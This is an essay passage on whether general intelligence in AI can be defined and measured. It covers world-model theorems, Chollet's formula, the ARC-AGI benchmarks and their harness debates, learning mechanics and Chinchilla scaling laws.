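Parts can also be reused at different levels of abstraction. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives the example of a language model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and has to add 3 to it. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name before. The post suggests that the model has something like an arithmetic module with a blank for a variable's name, and that more abstract modules fill in the blanks of simpler ones in the same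 way. A modest number of parts could then combine to handle an enormous number of questions. This is a guess about the model's internal workings based on its behaviour, and other explanations also fit the example.

### Must a general agent have a model of the world?

Beth's map is a simple world model. A world model is anything inside a system that lets the system predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that such a model need not reproduce every detail. Beth can find the hardware store without knowing the colour of its door.

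Not everyone has thought that intelligent agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can just keep sensing and reacting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent cannot avoid learning a model if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

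- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal can require up to n steps in order, and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

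Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see how the agent acts when given different goals can calculate an estimate of P, and the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose P = 0.5 and an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible. If it can handle only two-step goals, the error could be as large as 0.75, so the estimate is worthless. The maximum error falls to about 0.07 for 101-step goals and 0.007 for 10,001-step goals.

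The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will try to open a sticky door 100 times. Before starting, it must choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times and the goal that it opens more than k times. Its first move shows which it chose. If the door opens on 70 per cent of attempts, a competent robot will choose "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It will switch somewhere near 70, so an observer can work out how often the door opens by trying different values of k. This works even if the robot doesn't store the number 0.7 anywhere.

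The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

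*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose some actions at random. An agent that acts partly at random must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal a less accurate model. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

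Like Carnot's theorem, this result sets a limit that holds for any machine, whatever its design. An agent cannot be reliable at long tasks in a world it has not learned to predict. But "general" here means good at many goals in one environment. A robot could satisfy every assumption of the theorem in its own house and still fail in the house next door. Richens and colleagues say that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or how training produces the model.

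### From Deep Blue to language models

AI systems have become more general in several steps:

| System | What engineers supplied | What training supplied | What one trained system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | The rules of chess, a search method and most of the knowledge for judging positions | Small adjustments to that knowledge | Chess |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of a game, a search method and a learning algorithm | The ability to judge positions and moves | Chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), but only one of them |
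| MuZero (2019) | A search method and a learning algorithm | The same, plus a model of how the game responds to moves | One board game or Atari game |
| Large language models | A network design, a training method and a vast amount of text | Nearly all the system's knowledge and skills | Many tasks that users describe in words |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned each game by playing against itself, but it needed the game's rules to plan. MuZero planned with a world model it had learned, so the same algorithm could also play Atari games.

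With language models, the trained system itself became general. Predicting text is a single task, but the text includes recipes, computer programs and court judgments, and a model that predicts all of them well has to learn something about each. These texts also share a language and many patterns of reasoning, so what the model learns from one can help with another. Users can choose a task by describing it, without training a new system.

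Network designs also became more alike. Image-recognition programs once relied on features that engineers designed by hand. Networks with a built-in preference for local patterns replaced them, and designs with even weaker assumptions later replaced those networks. Transformers now handle images, speech and text. This trend fits the idea that real-world tasks share a lot of structure. But that idea explains the trend only after the fact, and nobody used it to predict which abilities a language model would have.

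Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this history that generality comes in degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has it or lacks it, by analogy with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. No computer has this ability only in part, and even very simple machines can have it. According to the post, people can likewise model any system that mathematics can describe, while language models only recombine abstractions they already have.

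The analogy shows that sharp thresholds are possible, but it gives little reason to think intelligence has one. Even by the post's account, a system just past the threshold would behave much like one just short of it, so the claim that a threshold exists is very hard to test. AI systems have since solved research-level mathematics problems. If they did so by recombining familiar ideas, then recombination can achieve much more than the post suggests.

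### Are humans general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that chess shows how specialised they are, because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess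 at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued the other side more fully in February 2026. They say that people define generality by what humans can do, then use humans as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen, considered by many the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and no human can navigate by echoes as bats do. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

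Goldfeder and colleagues are right that Turing-completeness proves little. An ordinary laptop is also approximately Turing-complete, and a patient person with enough paper could work through a chess program's calculations by hand over many lifetimes. Neither fact explains why people learn new skills so quickly. The chess argument is weak too. Alice beats Beth on the routes Alice has memorised, but Beth is still the more general driver. Similarly, losing to a chess program shows that humans are not the best at everything, but Hassabis never claimed they were.

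The two sides agree on most of the facts. Humans can learn far more kinds of task than a chess program or a mouse, but far fewer than all possible tasks. Whether to call that "general" is largely a choice of words.

The disagreement about what to build has more substance. Goldfeder and colleagues think AI researchers should aim for specialists, and that an AI that predicts protein shapes should not also have to fold laundry. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, and argue that a system that divides limited energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But the theorems give every possible problem equal weight, and the energy argument assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Beth, for example, does not have to divide her effort among 190 separate routes. Whether a broad system loses to a specialist therefore depends on how much the tasks share, and Goldfeder and colleagues'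 evidence of negative transfer is more relevant here than the theorems.

Specialist models can also form a general system if something chooses well between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could try 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keep the best one. With more than 99 per cent probability, that model's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. Choosing the right specialist therefore need not require a human expert. However, the calculation ignores the computation needed to try so many models, and the method cannot help if none of them suits the task.

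Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of abilities, but they do not say how to decide which tasks are useful, so a tester would still have to choose which skills to time.

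## Can generality be measured by how fast a system learns new tasks?

François Chollet proposed judging AI systems by how quickly they learn before Goldfeder and colleagues did, and he worked out a formula for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He began by observing that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence when developers know the task in advance. They can build in as much knowledge of it as they like, or supply unlimited practice, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else.

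### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In words, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information a system already contains when training starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training examples required. In symbols,

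I = average over T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where θ is the level of skill that counts as having learned task T, ω is how much the examiner values that skill, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training, C. The sum covers only the courses of training that bring the system up to θ, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so P = 0.2, and GD is 0.5 for both. The first program needs ten games, which give it 300 new bits, so E = 0.3. The second retains little from each game. It needs 100 games and 1,800 bits, many of them repeats of information it failed to absorb, so E = 1.8. Leaving out ω and θ, which are the same for both, the scores are

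first program: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1

second program: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25

A test of skill alone would give the same score to two programs that perform equally well, even if one learned the task and the other started with the whole solution. A measure of generalisation would give the second program zero, because it has nothing left to generalise. Deep Blue would therefore get no credit for chess, and neither would a look-up table of the best moves.

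GD is the fraction of the solution that is still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. In Chollet's example, a learner knows the labels of two points on a line, false for −0.75 and true for 0.15. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is true, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for the unexpected takes extra information, which the simplest program discards.

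The simplest rule fails in this example, but it would have been right if −0.1 had been false. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments suggest that simple explanations often do well on real data. Under Chollet's formula, a system gets no credit in those cases, because GD is zero whenever the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test. A system that saw the first thousand digits of π and worked out a short program for the rest would score zero, even though finding that program could be very difficult.

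### What nobody can compute

Chollet defines GD, P and E using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate any of them exactly. All three also require the shortest program that solves the task, which nobody knows even for chess. The probabilities of different courses of training are unknown for most real systems. The examiner chooses the remaining terms, ω and θ, and the list of tasks.

Chollet intends the formula mainly as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. In practice, he advises taking systems with similar priors, setting a level of skill on the same tasks, and seeing which system needs less experience to reach it.

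He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a scale for every possible mind. In his view, human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as a fit person can swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore limits the tasks to ones that matter to people. This makes the measure usable, but an octopus or an alien could excel at learning its own kind of task and still score badly.

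### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often.

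The puzzles use no words and rely only on knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. Each puzzle has its own rule, and a set of puzzles is hidden from developers. In this way Chollet tried to hold priors and experience roughly constant without calculating them.

The best language models took four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5 per cent.

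ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but included fewer puzzles that a program could solve by near-trivial means, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains. Its makers also tested it on many more people. The average human score was about 60 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which takes the figure from ARC Prize's website and notes that it is unclear which puzzles the figure covers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent.

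### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system built to play these games, 25 of them are public, 55 are semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and 55 are private games for its competition.

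The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize counts only actions that change the game, so thinking does not lower the score. This score is the closest the series has come to measuring E, although an action is only a rough unit of experience, since a single move may reveal a game's central rule or nothing at all.

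To set the baselines, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, and it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they finished. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents data on 458 of these participants. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of those players is even.

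Each level's baseline includes only people who completed it. A score of 100 per cent therefore means completing every level at the pace of a typical successful player, which few people would manage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The blogger momom2 complains that this scoring guarantees high human scores, penalises anything below them and leaves no room to measure superhuman play. The complaint has some merit. An AI that finished every level in three times the baseline number of actions would score only 11 per cent, so a low score can come from slow play as well as from complete failure. The cap of 115 per cent on each level also hides most of any advantage over people. However, ARC Prize publishes comparisons of action counts, which have neither problem.

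### From 0.5 to 100 per cent in eight months

At launch in March, the best model scored 0.51 per cent on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent in the spring. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with later figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Its two columns are for different harnesses.

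| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model uses its own company's memory features.

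### Forgetting between moves

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. They found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

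OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material when space ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard method, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September it was reporting results from both the standard harness and another it calls the Provider Adapter. The standard harness now lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

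ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort setting. So most of its shortfall on the standard harness came from losing access to that reasoning.

A harness with a shared, minimal interface is a reasonable way to compare different companies' models. A harness that preserves a model's earlier reasoning seems fairer for comparing it with people, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking.

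A harness can also provide much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, up from 13.3 per cent with the official harness, without any change to the model. Part of the gain came from replaying games on which the first attempt scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Anyone designing a harness also had access to the public games.

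That second point matters because a harness can fit particular games too closely. The technology site Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own testing, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 on another with a harness tuned to specific public games. Chollet would therefore ban harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer can use.

Advice such as "write the rules as a program and test it" is harder to classify. Chollet's 2019 paper separates knowledge about the world, which a test should hold constant, from strategies for learning, which are part of intelligence itself. Under that distinction, Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the combined system more intelligent, but some of that intelligence came from the people who designed the harness.

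### How Astra played

With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve, because they would have to explore more. It has since found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

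Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to the lengths of mechanisms identified by colour numbers. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that it is carrying nothing. With notes like these, a player can work out the effects of several moves before making any of them.

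In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what it observed. These programs amount to a world model that people can read, whereas Richens and colleagues had to infer an agent's model from its choices.

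A system can be efficient in its actions but still use a lot of money or computing power. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet deliberately left computing power out of his main formula, though he suggested that others could add it.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize also holds a public competition with tighter limits. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so competitors cannot use the largest commercial models or see the private tasks. The results of 4 December 2026 included the first grand prize for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams passed the 85 per cent threshold. The group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with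 72.56 per cent. Nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score on that track.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. The system used a downloadable language model, compressed to run on a small number of chips. While playing, it kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and the scripts it could reuse. It learned each new game only through these files and the current conversation, without changing the model's parameters. On the public leaderboards, which are separate from the final private results, it scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than to a single decisive component.

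The competition makes it harder to attribute the high scores to leaked answers or vast amounts of computation at test time. But the language model in Frieder's entry had already been trained before it encountered any of the games.

### How much did the models already know?

That earlier training is the biggest obstacle to reading an ARC-AGI score as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes within a game, which is part of E, but the score includes no measure of P. P covers only information relevant to the task, so training on much of the internet does not by itself show that a model has large priors. Chollet points out that his formula hardly penalises a system for knowledge it cannot use. Millions of pages about medieval history, for example, would add almost nothing to P for a game about sliding blocks.

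If Astra's training included practice on thousands of similar games, its high score could reflect a lot of prior information and only moderate intelligence. If its training contained little that was relevant, the formula would rate its intelligence as very high. Nobody can calculate which is closer to the truth. The human players' prior knowledge is also uncertain, because most adults have seen video games, although the test is meant to rely only on basic knowledge.

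Some researchers reduce P by training systems from scratch. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is given, solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer for an hour and a half on only the puzzles. He argues that the test is still far from solved for anyone interested in learning from little data. However, Chollet's method cannot rank these systems against a language model that scores 98.5 per cent, because it compares how much experience systems need to reach the same level of skill.

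### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model AGI. Under its definition, an AGI must be able to learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 covers one narrow family of skills. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. A new employee, by contrast, deals with colleagues who change their minds, and he or she may have to decide which problem is worth solving.

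The result is still good evidence that these systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training. Astra had not seen the semi-private games, and it worked out their rules in fewer actions than most successful human players needed. This is the kind of learning Chollet had in mind in 2019, at least within a single game.

An ARC score is weaker evidence about other tasks. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a system with human-level performance on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, and compared it with earlier hopes that a machine able to play chess would have broad abilities. He also wrote that a good benchmark should come with statistical evidence that success on it predicts success at real work, and that ARC had none. Such evidence is needed because a score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in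 July but has solved open problems in mathematics, which nobody would have expected if they took the score as a measure of general ability. Aguilera Briones sees a risk that this approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles.

### Replacing the test

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It would be the fourth version in about eight years. Replacing a test does not by itself discredit the concept it is supposed to measure. Temperature is still a sound concept even though mercury freezes at about −39 degrees Celsius and people need other thermometers in colder places. But two thermometers can be compared over the range where both work, and thermodynamics explains why they should agree.

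The ARC-AGI tests have no common scale of this kind. On ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Each test has its own zero point and its own kind of difficulty, and nobody can use GD to convert between them. ARC Prize also designs each new version around tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, with the stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. That gap is useful to track, but it depends on the weaknesses of the latest models, and different models would have led to different tasks.

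Chollet's definition could still be right, because it does not mention grids or games. It would then have much the same problem as Legg and Hutter's, which is also an exact formula that nobody can calculate, with tests only loosely connected to it. Nor did the formula help the people who knew it best predict what happened in 2026, since they expected AI to keep needing more actions than humans. It can describe a fast learner once someone has built one, but it does not explain why Astra learned so much faster than GPT-5.5.

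## Can abilities be predicted from how a neural network is built and trained?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 are both neural networks, and a theory that starts from the choices their makers made in building and training them might explain why one learns new games so much faster than the other. The main choices are the network's design, data, task and learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The size of these changes depends on a setting called the learning rate.

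Researchers can record every parameter at every training step, but billions of them change at once and affect one another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still expect a theory to emerge, which they call "learning mechanics". It would describe averages over many parameters, much as the theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. As evidence, they cite networks simple enough to solve exactly, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, simple laws found by experiment, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that very different networks share.

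### Five results about training

The simplest solvable networks are deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by weights and adds up the results. In the smallest case, two weights have to multiply to a target s, the strength of some pattern in the data. If both weights start small and equal, their product u grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.001, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.0, but takes until time 3.5 to half-learn one of strength 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting values, a large linear network behaves like many such pairs side by side, so it learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complex ones, which fits the bias towards simplicity that Goldblum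 and colleagues found.

Infinitely wide networks learn in one of two ways, depending on how strongly their designers scale down the output as the width grows. In "lazy" learning, each parameter barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a different output. In "rich" learning, the neurons change a lot and come to respond to useful features of the data. In finite networks too, changing the scale of the output can determine whether the network learns features. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons gathered around the three directions that the small network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

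One law found by experiment concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the network's current position. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is sw²/2, where w is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to

(1 − ηs)w

If η is 0.02 and s is 90, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so the network overshoots the bottom but gets closer to it. If s is 110, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so the network moves further away each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 100 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks learned to classify images, using all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists have since worked out that it stops rising because growing overshoots push the network towards flatter parts of the landscape, which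 lowers the sharpness again. They still can't explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

The most practical result lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one. With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate gets smaller as the network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size. The theory of infinitely wide networks suggested a different way of scaling the settings, known as μP, which kept the best learning rate nearly constant across widths in tests on transformers.

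Finally, networks of different designs can learn almost the same thing. Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image. Given the same noise, diffusion models with different designs produced nearly identical pictures. Language and image models also seem to represent information in more similar ways as they improve, but a 2026 study that Simon and colleagues cite found that this trend depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

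These results provide part of what a bottom-up account should, because they derive facts about training from the learning rule. But those facts are about speeds, settings and averages, and we couldn't use them to predict that a network will be able to translate French.

### Open questions and a sceptical review

Simon and colleagues list ten questions that they expect learning mechanics to answer within a decade:

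- Which simple models of fully nonlinear learning have exact solutions?
- What structure in natural data do networks exploit?
- Do networks prefer functions that are simple in some exact sense?
- What is a "feature" inside a network, mathematically?
- Are finite networks best understood as approximations to infinite ones?
- Can theory explain every training setting, and make the settings unnecessary?
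- Can theory predict how quickly loss falls as networks and datasets grow?
- How does sharpness affect what a network learns and how well it generalises?
- Why do some versions of gradient descent work better than others?
- In what sense do differently trained models learn similar representations?

Several of these questions are close to the question of why some systems generalise, so a theory that answered them would be a large step towards a theory of intelligence. But much is still missing, including an understanding of the data, the features and what simplicity means.

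*Quick paper review*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is rules like μP, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. The review also argues that learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it met its goals, because those goals do not include identifying the algorithm inside a particular network.

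A commenter on *Quick paper review* suggested instead that the abilities of leading language models may come from the data, since sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about them. The reviewer replied that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner must matter as well. Both points are right, and Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the data and the learner. A well-known 2016 result showed that networks that generalise well from correctly labelled images can also memorise images with random labels, from which there is nothing to generalise. The networks had the same design in both cases, so design alone cannot explain why they generalise well.

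### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known quantitative predictions in deep learning are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data or its computing power. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the formula

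L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of data.

From several hundred training runs, they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

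L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to always choosing among about seven equally likely tokens (e^1.94 ≈ 7). Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.029.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since revised these values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and for Chinchilla's compute budget the published formula gives an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. But Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave an optimum close to Chinchilla's actual size and amount of training data. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the conflict to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding in the published values, which biased the predictions. The reported margins of error were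 also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit on data reconstructed from the original plots, the result agreed with the other two methods.

Such a formula is still hard to fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the result with the lowest error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla data points and got different values depending on whether the program compared losses or their logarithms.

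A close fit also does not guarantee a good forecast. *Skaling* (2026) tested a Chinchilla-type formula that explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in one set of training runs, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When it was fitted to fewer runs, its error far outside the range quadrupled. The paper's own formula cut that larger error by more than 80 per cent, but when both formulas were fitted to the full data, it was barely more accurate than the Chinchilla-type formula far outside the range.

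### Why power laws?

The last two terms are power laws, which means that each doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a fixed fraction. Researchers have several explanations for this, most of which start with the data.

One theory treats learning as filling in the gaps between examples. If the examples vary along d independent directions, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many examples. Errors therefore fall as a power of the amount of data, and more slowly when d is large.

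Another, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats knowledge as many separate pieces that a model either has or lacks. Suppose that the usefulness of the k-th most useful piece is proportional to 1/k^(1+c), and that a model learns the most useful pieces first. After it has learned n pieces, the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to 1/n^c. The loss therefore follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each piece suddenly. With c = 0.34, doubling the number of pieces removes about a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, points out that a theory that predicted the exponents would help test this picture.

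A third explanation is that a network's features interfere with one another less as the network gets wider. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which causes the interference.

All three can produce a curve of the right shape, so the shape is weak evidence for any of them. A better test would be to calculate the exponents from the data and the network's design before training. Simon and colleagues report some recent progress, but no theory can do this reliably in realistic settings. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says an exponent's exact value matters less than what calculating it would require, because the exponent depends on the data, the design and the training algorithm together.

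Until then, scaling laws are closer to a careful table of how steam engines perform at different sizes than to Carnot's theorem. Engineers can use the table to estimate the performance of a somewhat larger engine of the same design, but it gives them no reason to expect a new design to follow the same curve.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss as a shared measure of AI progress. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. He published the losses of OpenAI's models after this stage. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for things like solving problems correctly.

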